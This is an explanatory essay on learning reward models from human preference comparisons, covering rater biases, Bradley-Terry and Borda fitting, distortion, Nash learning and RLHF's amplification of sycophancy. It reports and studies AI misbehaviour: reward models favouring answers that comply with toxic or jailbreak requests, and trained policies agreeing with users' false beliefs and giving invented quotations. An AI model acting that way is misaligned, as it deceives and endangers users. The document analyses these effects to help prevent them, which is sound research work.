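All of these studies started with a suspicion about one feature and tested it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead derived the features from the data. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild each difference from a vocabulary of 32 features, using about four at a time. A language model described each feature in words based on five pairs in which the feature was especially strong, and the researchers discarded descriptions that didn't match the feature on new pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

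They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with an objectively correct answer. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (public votes on chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
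| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

The results for HH-RLHF and Reddit fit what Hosking and colleagues found about confidence. They also suggest that few raters behave like the one in the previous section, who chose the question about yeast because it would lead to a better answer. Other preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF.

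The sustainability result shows how easy it is to misread such a feature. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what people had asked, so the raters were penalising a digression. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic itself, including in answers to people who had asked about it. The researchers stress that these are correlations, and a model can learn a feature that didn't cause the raters' choices.

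In the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer had correctly refused a toxic request, the other had often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on a set of safety tests rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Guessing would score 25%, so the much lower 8.9% means that the original reward model had learned the voters' preference accurately.

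A label also can't record a preference about something on which the two answers don't differ. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and the answers differed mostly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and those differed in content. The two datasets therefore measure different things because their answers were generated differently.

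On average, the extracted features achieved about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, uses a simpler method for the same purpose. A language model reads batches of ten labelled comparisons and proposes criteria that might explain the choices, a second pass merges duplicates, and a regression assigns weights to the rest. In one run this left twelve criteria, including whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The method predicted 72.8% of clear preferences among people whose labels it had not seen, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge directly. Participants repeated their own clear choices 74% of the time, so there may be little left to predict. However, the test had only 291 comparisons.

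### Close in value, or hard to see?

Raters can split almost evenly between two answers that differ greatly. Suppose two answers to the bread question give the same sound advice, but one also cites the invented baking study. Few raters will look up the study, so they may split about evenly, even though most would reject that answer if they knew the study was invented. A Bradley-Terry model would then give the two answers nearly equal scores, just as it would if they differed only in wording.

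Xing separates the two cases with a formula in which the log-odds of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 are

$$\ell = b + a\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the rater would see after considering everything relevant. The attention $a$ is the rater's sharpness, which can now vary from pair to pair. The default $b$ covers whatever tilts the choice regardless of value, such as the order of the answers or an appealing layout. Xing treats the formula as an assumption, motivated by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the cost of getting information. Under that theory, $a$ is one divided by the cost of information, so doubling the cost of checking a difference halves its influence on the choice.

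Say that 60% of raters choose the first answer, so $\ell$ is about 0.41. All of these explanations fit exactly:

| Default $b$ | Attention $a$ | Difference $\Delta$ | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 | The first answer is slightly better, and raters can see it |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 | The first answer is much better, but the difference is hard to see |
| 0.41 | 0 | Anything | Raters don't register the difference and choose by habit |
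| 0.81 | 0.1 | −4 | The second answer is much better, but the first looks better at a glance |

For any values of $a$ and $\Delta$, setting $b = \ell - a\Delta$ reproduces the observed share. More labels only make the estimate of $\ell$ more precise. Comparing more pairs doesn't help either, because each new pair has its own attention and default. Even if we knew that every default was zero, any set of values that agreed with the majority on each pair would still fit, given suitable levels of attention. The choices would then show which answer in each pair was better, but not by how much.

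A default can also be perfectly consistent. If raters give every confident answer the same bonus whatever they compare it with, Bradley-Terry scores fit their choices exactly, with the bonus built into the score, so the fit won't reveal it. Uneven attention, however, can leave contradictions among the labels. The next section describes how Xing looks for such contradictions in public votes on chatbots.

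The formula also implies a minimum number of labels. Take the easiest possible task, in which the default is zero, the attention is known, and the developer only has to decide whether the difference is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$. To keep the chance of error at or below $\epsilon$, Xing proves that any method needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\epsilon)^2}{a^2\delta^2}$$

labels. Because attention enters as a square, a tenth of the attention raises this minimum a hundredfold. With $\delta = 1$ and a 5% chance of error, the minimum is 4 labels at an attention of 1 and 324 at an attention of 0.1. A plain majority vote needs more than the minimum, about 11 labels in the first case and 1,100 in the second. At an attention of zero, no number of labels is enough.

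If raters split evenly because nobody can see the difference between two responses, more labels are almost worthless, and developers would do better to pay a few people to look up the citation. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, however, near-even pairs look like the best ones to send out for more labels, because a label carries the most information when raters are evenly split.

Attention is hard to measure in preference data because nobody knows the true difference, so Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant had six times the effective attention of the least sensitive, who by the square rule would need about 36 times as many trials to detect an equally small difference. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much,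 but almost none (0.0001 bits) about the size of the difference alone. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could therefore add information about the size of a difference, but they may not help with an invented citation, since a rater who doesn't suspect it has no reason to slow down.

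### What averaging can remove

Comparisons are still a reasonable method. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, which accompanies his textbook, gives the main argument for them, which is that judging an answer is much easier than writing one. Comparisons also remove differences in how people use a rating scale. A strict rater might give two answers 2 and 3 while a generous rater gives them 4 and 5, but both would choose the second answer.

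It is less certain that comparisons produce more agreement than ratings. Hosking and colleagues collected absolute ratings because earlier research had found the best agreement when people saw several outputs together and rated each one. HelpSteer2, which used scores, also had a higher kappa than MultiPref, which used direct comparisons, but the two differed in too many other ways for a fair test. Much of the benefit may come from seeing the answers side by side, whether raters then score them or choose between them.

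If raters' slips are independent, averaging over many labels still shows which answer they prefer, although the preference looks weaker than it is. Suppose 75% of attentive raters prefer answer A, but a fifth of all choices are random clicks. A's share falls to 70%, and the score gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.85. With enough labels, the developer can measure the 70% precisely, and A still wins.

A bias that raters share can reverse the majority's choice. Suppose that 73% of people who checked the facts would choose a careful answer over a confident but wrong one, which is a log-odds of 1. If a confident tone shifts everyone's log-odds by 1.5 toward the wrong answer, the careful answer wins only 38% of the time. With ten raters, the result might still go either way. With 10,000, the share will be within about a percentage point of 38%, and the developer will be almost certain that the wrong answer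 is better. Averaging removes only errors that vary from label to label, and here the tone affects every label in the same way. Training can then make the preference for a confident tone stronger than it was in the labels, as a later section explains.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could produce a shared bias of this kind. If raters spend months under strain, for instance because they also label disturbing content, the strain might change which answers appeal to them, and in the same direction. This is a hypothesis, and they have no data on it yet. But they also make the general point that quality control based on agreement between raters can't detect a shared bias, whatever its cause. It could even make things worse, because when most raters miss an invented study in an answer, the one who looks it up will disagree with the rest.

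## What is lost when many judgements become one number?

Two raters who disagree about a pair of answers may each be reporting their own preference accurately. A standard reward model can't represent that, because its input includes the prompt and the answers but not the rater's identity, and it gives each answer a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, facts the rater knew that weren't in the model's input, and momentary lapses that make the same rater choose differently on another day.

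"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college and is trained on feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority saves a little reading time, while some poorer students never find out how they could afford college. Every rater in the example is honest and attentive, and the harm comes from how the reward model combines their choices.

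### The fitted score counts wins

With a single pair of answers, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted share of choices equals the observed share. With several answers to the same prompt, each score affects several pairs at once, and it may be impossible to match them all. If developers compare all pairs equally often and each answer can have any score, the loss is lowest when

$$\sum_{z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z}P(y\succ z)\quad\text{for every answer } y.$$

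The fit therefore gets each answer's average win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. If we count a comparison of an answer with itself as half a win, the left side of the equation is the same rising function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so a higher average win rate always means a higher score. This average is called the Borda count, after an 18th-century voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count whatever the hidden context is. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), Zermelo derived the equation before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

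Ranking by average win rate can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer bread answer A, which names one likely cause, to B, which lists eight. With only these two answers, A scores higher. Now the developers add C, a copy of B with a typo. Everyone prefers B to C, and the same 60% of raters prefer A to C. A's average win rate stays at 60%, but B's rises from 40% to 70%, so B now ranks above A even though most raters prefer A.

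| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one cause) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B (list) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C (list with typo) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

B now has the highest score, and the fitted model predicts that it beats A 58% of the time, although it actually loses 60–40. The raters' opinions of A and B are the same as before. B's average rose only because it had an easy opponent. (If nobody had minded the typo and raters had split evenly between B and C, B's average would have been 45% and A would have stayed ahead.)

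Near-duplicates like these are common because a language model tends to produce many versions of a few basic answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight when it has many close neighbours, but someone still has to define "close". They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. The rule then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A would come first. But the vote also erases the difference between a 51% win and a 99% win.

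One advantage of the Borda count is that it favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates, though critics say this rewards blandness. The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example, A's supporters could return A to first place by pretending to prefer the list with the typo, which would lower B's average to 40%. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a fitting method, the Median-of-MLEs, that removes most of this incentive.

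A real reward model can do worse than the Borda count because its scores all depend on the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. Such a model has limited flexibility, so fitting the distinctions that matter most across all the comparisons can mean getting a unanimous but less influential pair wrong.

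### Strong preferences and weak ones

The Borda count also doesn't measure how much each choice matters to the person making it. Suppose that for 80% of people answer A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, while for the other 20% A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. B has the higher average value, 0.60 against 0.48. But if people always choose the answer they value more, A wins 80% of the votes.

When people sometimes make mistakes, the result depends on their sharpness $a$:

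| Sharpness $a$ | The 80% choose A | The 20% choose A | Overall share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 47.5% | 49.7% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 26.9% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 0.005% | 58.5% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 0% | 80% |

At a sharpness of 1, B wins because the majority's small preference for A barely affects its choices, while the minority's large preference for B has a clear effect. As with a single rater, mistakes carry some information about how strongly people feel. When gaps in value are small relative to the noise, the share choosing A is roughly $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{4}$ times the average difference in value, where $a$ is the sharpness. That average is what a developer would want to know. Above a sharpness of about 5, A wins, because the minority already chooses B nearly every time, while the majority still chooses A more often as sharpness rises.

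Noisier raters reduce the distortion, but they also weaken the signal. A developer would need about 1,000 labels at a sharpness of 1, and about 75,000 at 0.1, for a simple majority vote to favour B 95% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an answer's Borda count, for raters who make no mistakes, as its average percentile across the raters' own rankings. One rater's top answer might change their life while another rater only slightly prefers theirs, but both top places count the same. The fitted order matches the order of average value when raters' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. Without a condition like this, no method can always recover the order of average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

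The fit can also get the order wrong when the majority is right about every pair. In the typo example, suppose A is worth 1 to its supporters and 0 to everyone else, while B is worth 0.5 to everyone and C is worth 0.4. The averages are then 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. In every pair, the majority prefers the one with the higher average, but the fit still puts B first.

Average value is itself a debatable goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a method that gave full weight to how strongly people feel could end up serving whichever group had the most extreme preferences, which might be dangerous. Average value is still a useful minimum standard, because a model that serves its users poorly even on average is hard to defend.

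### How much average value can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility of the trained policy. A method's distortion is this ratio for the worst possible population. In the 80–20 example at a sharpness of 10, a policy that always gives A achieves an average utility of 0.48, and the best achievable is 0.60, so the ratio is 1.25.

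Their analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with the same sharpness for everyone. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any form for each prompt. When each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{a}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-a}}{1-e^{-a}}.$$

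Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to scores covered below, achieves exactly this. If nothing limits how far the policy drifts from the base policy, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the same expression. For very sharp raters, the distortion is also at least about $a$, which is twice the optimum.

| Sharpness $a$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion (Nash learning) | Upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit |
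|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce identical labels. At a sharpness of 10, suppose that 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one, so every pair splits 50–50. The special answer's average utility is five times that of any other, but the labels don't show which answer it is, so if there are many answers, a guess will almost certainly miss it.

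A drift limit makes the worst case for RLHF much worse, because RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with sharpness. The proof uses three answers, X, Y and Z. Nearly everyone values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0, while a tiny minority values only Y. Almost all the comparisons involve Z, so the scores of X and Y depend on how often each beats Z. Both almost always lose, but Y gets slightly more wins from its few supporters than X gets from other people's mistakes, so Y scores higher. The base policy almost never produces Z, and the drift limit prevents training from changing that. This leaves X and Y, and the trained policy picks Y because it has the higher score.

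With a sharpness of 10 and a minority of one person in 5,000, Y's average utility is about a 500th of X's. This requires Z to appear in the comparisons about 21,000 times as often as X or Y. Developers are unlikely to collect such data, so the example is more useful as a warning against labelling one set of answers and then training a policy that mostly gives others. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena (another name for LMArena), which ranks models with a Bradley-Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. If some pairs of models are more likely to be compared than others, there is no limit on how much less useful the top-ranked model could be than another on the list.

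### When no score fits the choices

In the 80–20 example, the Bradley-Terry model fits the choices perfectly, because some gap between two scores can reproduce any split. With three or more answers, there may be no scores that fit. If every log-odds is a difference between two scores, then the log-odds around any loop must add up to zero:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

Xing proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, there are scores that reproduce all the choices exactly.

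*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a classic example of a population that fails this test. A third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has log-odds of $\ln 2$, so the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.08. If developers collect equally many labels for each pair, the three answers get the same score. If they never compare A with C, A scores highest, and if they never compare A with B, B does. The raters are the same in all three cases, so the ranking changes only because the developers chose different pairs.

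The preference margins around a loop of comparisons can fail to add up even when the majorities don't form a cycle, as in Xing's earlier example of raters with uneven attention.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Observed share | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Attention multiplied by the difference in value gives log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, these add up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4, or 2, whereas consistent scores would make them add up to zero. For scores to fit the first and last rows, A would have to beat C 92% of the time, rather than 60%. The best compromise gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0. B comes first because it wins 64% of its comparisons on average (the Borda count), while A wins 60%. The choice of pairs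 matters here too, since A would come first if raters compared A with B one and a half times as often as they compared the other pairs.

Xing looked for such contradictions in 57,477 public votes on 64 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 chatbots. Xing split the log-odds into a part that a single score per chatbot can represent and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. To check how much of this could come from random variation in the votes, Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which a single score per chatbot was exactly right. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was rarely as large as in the real data ($p = 0.008$).

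Contradictions therefore seem to exist, but they are small. Compared with the observed shares, the best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a correction for noise. (A fair coin toss carries one bit.) The evidence for contradictions also weakens to $p = 0.06$ if ties count as half a win for each side. The cyclic part was largest for coding prompts, as expected if limited attention were the cause, but there were too few votes to be sure. Xing notes that mixing different people and prompts could produce the same pattern.

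A single score loses very little when it is used to rank chatbots by overall popularity. The same may not be true for individual answers, because contradictions on particular prompts could cancel out when averaged over thousands of prompts. A good fit also doesn't mean that the scores reflect average value, since the fit is perfect in the 80–20 example and the order is still wrong.

### Two criteria in one score

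Developers can introduce hidden context too. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on all the labels has no input that identifies which criterion the rater used.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers), where one answer was safe and the other complied. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The last two rows of the table are for a different kind of reward model, described below.

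| Reward model | Labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, ordinary ranking | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious ranking | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model trained on harmlessness alone is nearly always right about jailbreaks but does no better than chance on helpfulness. Combining the labels gives a compromise in which a very helpful answer can win despite being harmful. The balance between the two criteria depends partly on how many labels of each kind the developers happened to collect. The researchers tested the reward models but didn't train chatbots with them, so the table doesn't show how often a finished chatbot would comply.

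If the developers recorded which question each rater was answering, they can train two reward models and decide explicitly how to combine them. This makes the trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that reward models with several criteria generally still add the scores into one number before making a decision, as rubrics often do.

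Often nobody recorded the context, for example when raters simply understood the same instructions differently. For these cases Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $s$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

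where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training uses the same labels as before. If raters disagree about an answer in ways that its mean can't explain, the fit tends to give it a wider spread. The other version, used for the table, divides the scale into fixed levels and gives each level a probability.

The method detected the mixture of criteria. In the version that used bell curves, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. The researchers then ranked answers cautiously, using the score that the model estimated each answer had only a 1% chance of falling below. As the table shows, this cut the other version's jailbreak rate to 13.4% without reducing agreement about helpfulness. With bell curves, the rate fell less, from 30.5% to 20.3%, and agreement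 fell by two percentage points. The improvement came from the cautious ranking, since with ordinary ranking both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the standard model.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also works with score distributions and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case. But the proof that comparisons alone may not determine average value still applies when scores are distributions. The formula above treats the scores of two answers as independent, even though one rater judges both. In the 80–20 example, the people who get nothing from A are the people who love B. A cautious ranking would probably also penalise an answer that is merely controversial.

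### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback does without scores altogether. Developers train a model that looks at two answers together and predicts how often raters would choose the first. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the best policy without a drift penalty always gives that answer. This policy therefore gives A in both the typo example and Xing's example, where a Bradley-Terry fit chooses B. When the majority preferences form a cycle, as with the three equal groups, the best policy gives each answer a third of the time.

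Nash learning has low distortion because this contest is symmetric. Whatever the drift limit, the policy Nash learning picks wins at least half the time against every rival within that limit, including the one with the highest average utility. A policy that wins that often can't be too far behind in utility, because a rater's choice probability can't exceed one, however strong the preference. The guarantee holds however developers sample the pairs, so the example with X, Y and Z doesn't affect it.

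Some evidence suggests that the method works for language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a summarisation experiment in which one version won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF, but notes that training is harder because the policy has to improve against an opponent that is also changing. Pásztor and colleagues add that random answers are undesirable where users need consistency. In their alternative, one policy gives an answer and a second policy sees it and tries to produce a better one. When preferences go in a circle, repeating the second step takes the user through all the answers in turn. In their experiments, the second policy beat both RLHF and Nash learning.

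Huang and colleagues keep the ordinary score and add a component for cyclic preferences. This improved results on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23% with a small base model, Gemma-2B-it. Such a small gain is about what we would expect if cycles are as minor as they appear in the Arena votes.

Nash learning also does little for a minority. In the 80–20 example with a sharpness of 10, it chooses A, as RLHF does. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two groups that are almost equal in size and prefer different answers. Without a drift penalty, both methods always give the answer that the slightly larger group prefers, and if a few people change their minds, both switch completely to the other answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning covers average utility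 in the whole population but not in any group within it.

### Separate scores for different people

Kim and colleagues would rather have the policy give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first, but pairwise shares don't determine how many people do. Suppose half of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet B is the favourite of nobody in the first population and of half the people in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which sets of first-choice shares are consistent with the pairwise data and choose a policy that does reasonably well across them.

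Knowing which labels came from the same person helps a great deal in identifying how preferences differ across a population. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split into two camps with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences. Collecting this information takes almost no extra work, because developers usually get many labels from each rater and only have to record who made them.

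Another option is to learn a separate score for each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a single model to infer a new user's reward from a few of their comparisons. The method assumes that people all care about the same known features and differ only in how they weight them. Separate policies for groups are harder to manage when the groups overlap. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, covering every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ policies (1,024 for ten groups), and the labels would be divided among them.

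Personal scores are most useful when each person gets their own answer and nobody else is affected. They don't help much with harmful requests, because the Arena voters who preferred chatbots that complied with toxic requests would get chatbots that comply more often.

### The case for a single score

A single score is easy to use and check, and the worst cases described above may be rare. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond to the exponential distortion result. (Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They analyse a version of RLHF with clipped rewards and find that its performance depends on how closely the answers that raters compare match the answers that the base policy gives. When the two distributions are the same, the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. When they differ, some loss is unavoidable,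 but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This result makes the example with X, Y and Z less worrying, because that example depends on an enormous mismatch. Developers can also act on it by collecting comparisons on the base policy's own answers instead of reusing labels from other models. But it can't remove the loss that Gölz and colleagues proved no method can avoid when each person gives one comparison and nothing limits drift, because the labels in that proof contain no information about which answer is best.

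The defence is also about averages. In the 80–20 example with a sharpness of 10, a policy that always gives A has a ratio of only 1.25, but a fifth of the people get an answer worth nothing to them.

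## Can one predict which way the reward will push a model?

A single score makes training easier to analyse, though it may leave out much of what raters wanted. With a fixed reward model, developers can calculate whether training will make a given behaviour more or less common. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) did this for agreement with a user's false beliefs. They found that under light optimisation pressure, agreement becomes more common if the base policy's agreeing answers score higher on average than its other answers. Developers can check this before training starts, using only a sample of the base policy's answers and their scores.

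### The covariance rule

One of their test prompts asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and the user adds that they think it can, but it can't. Suppose the base policy agrees with the user 30% of the time and corrects them the other 70%. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees and 0 if it corrects, so a policy's average $g$ is the share of its answers that agree.

The trained policy multiplies each answer's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and divides by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base policy's answers. Writing $\mathbb{E}_0$ for an average over those base answers, the trained policy's share of agreement is therefore $\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\beta r}]/Z$. Subtracting the base share gives the change:

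$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]-\mathbb{E}_0[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\beta r}]-\mathbb{E}_0[g]\,\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\beta r}]}{Z}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,\,e^{\beta r})}{Z}.$$

The top line is a covariance, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers than corrections. $Z$ is always positive, so the covariance alone determines the direction. The formula is exact at any pressure. $g$ can be any bounded measurement of an answer, such as the share of its claims that are false.

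When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$ and $Z$ is close to 1. The change is then approximately

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,r)=\beta\,p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where $p$ is the base share of agreement and the bars are average scores. The right-hand side holds for any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't.

Suppose every agreeing answer about muscle scores 0.5 and every correction scores 0.2. At $\beta=1$, the approximation predicts that agreement will rise by $0.3\times0.7\times0.3$, or 6.3 percentage points. The exact rise is 6.6 points, from 30% to about 37%. At $\beta=10$, agreement reaches 90%.

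The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the base policy nearly always does the same thing, so training changes its behavior slowly. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same scores would raise agreement by about a third of a percentage point at $\beta=1$. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification almost disappears when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes. This holds under light optimization, but at $\beta=10$ agreement would rise from 1% to 17%.

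The change in agreement over a set of prompts is the average of the changes on each prompt, so agreement can rise overall while falling on many prompts.

### When average scores point the wrong way

Now suppose a user believes that astronauts can easily see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. The base policy again agrees 30% of the time, and corrections again score 0.2. Of the agreeing answers, 99% score 0. The other 1% score 3 because they support the claim with an invented quotation from an astronaut. Agreeing answers average 0.03, so the approximation predicts that training will reduce agreement.

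| Optimisation pressure β | Agreement on muscle | Agreement on the Great Wall | Great Wall answers with the invented quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 37% | 29.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 44% | 59% | 47% |
| 3 | 51% | 95% | 94% |

Agreement does dip at first. But as $\beta$ rises from 1 to 2, the multiplier on the invented quotation, $e^{3\beta}$, grows from 20 to 403, while the multiplier on corrections grows only from 1.2 to 1.5. The invented quotation, which the base policy gave three times in a thousand, soon makes up nearly half of all answers.

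Shapira and colleagues also prove a version of the rule that explains the turn. As $\beta$ increases, agreement changes at a rate equal to the covariance of agreement and reward among the *current* policy's answers. By $\beta=0.65$, quotations are common enough to raise the average score of agreeing answers to 0.2, the same as corrections, and agreement rises from there. In their own example the roles are reversed, and rare, high-scoring corrections eventually overtake agreement, so strong pressure can also help.

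Average scores are thus a poor guide to the effects of heavy training, even if a developer measures them perfectly. The exact formula would give the right prediction, but it depends on rare answers that a sample can easily miss. A developer who drew 128 answers from the base policy would have a 68% chance of seeing no invented quotations. Repeating the check partway through training is more reliable, because by $\beta=1$ a sample of the same size would almost certainly contain several invented quotations.

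Best-of-N has its own exact formula. If $U(y)$ is the share of base answers that score no higher than $y$, and no two answers tie, the change is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

The formula uses only an answer's rank, so it does not matter whether the invented quotation scores 3 or 0.21. On the muscle question, best-of-N picks an agreeing answer unless all the draws are corrections, so agreement is 51% with two draws and 76% with four. On the Great Wall question, it picks an agreeing answer only if the draws include a quotation or contain no corrections. Agreement falls to 9% with two draws and 2% with four, and it takes about 119 draws to get back to 30%. Researchers often use best-of-N as a substitute for training because it takes less compute, but here a researcher using best-of-16 would expect the reward to nearly eliminate agreement, while training at $\beta=2$ doubles it.

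### From rater bias to a gap in the reward

Why would agreeing answers score higher in the first place? Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. For each such pair, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. Then average over pairs, drawing both answers from the base policy:

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer chosen})}{P(\text{correction chosen})}\right].$$

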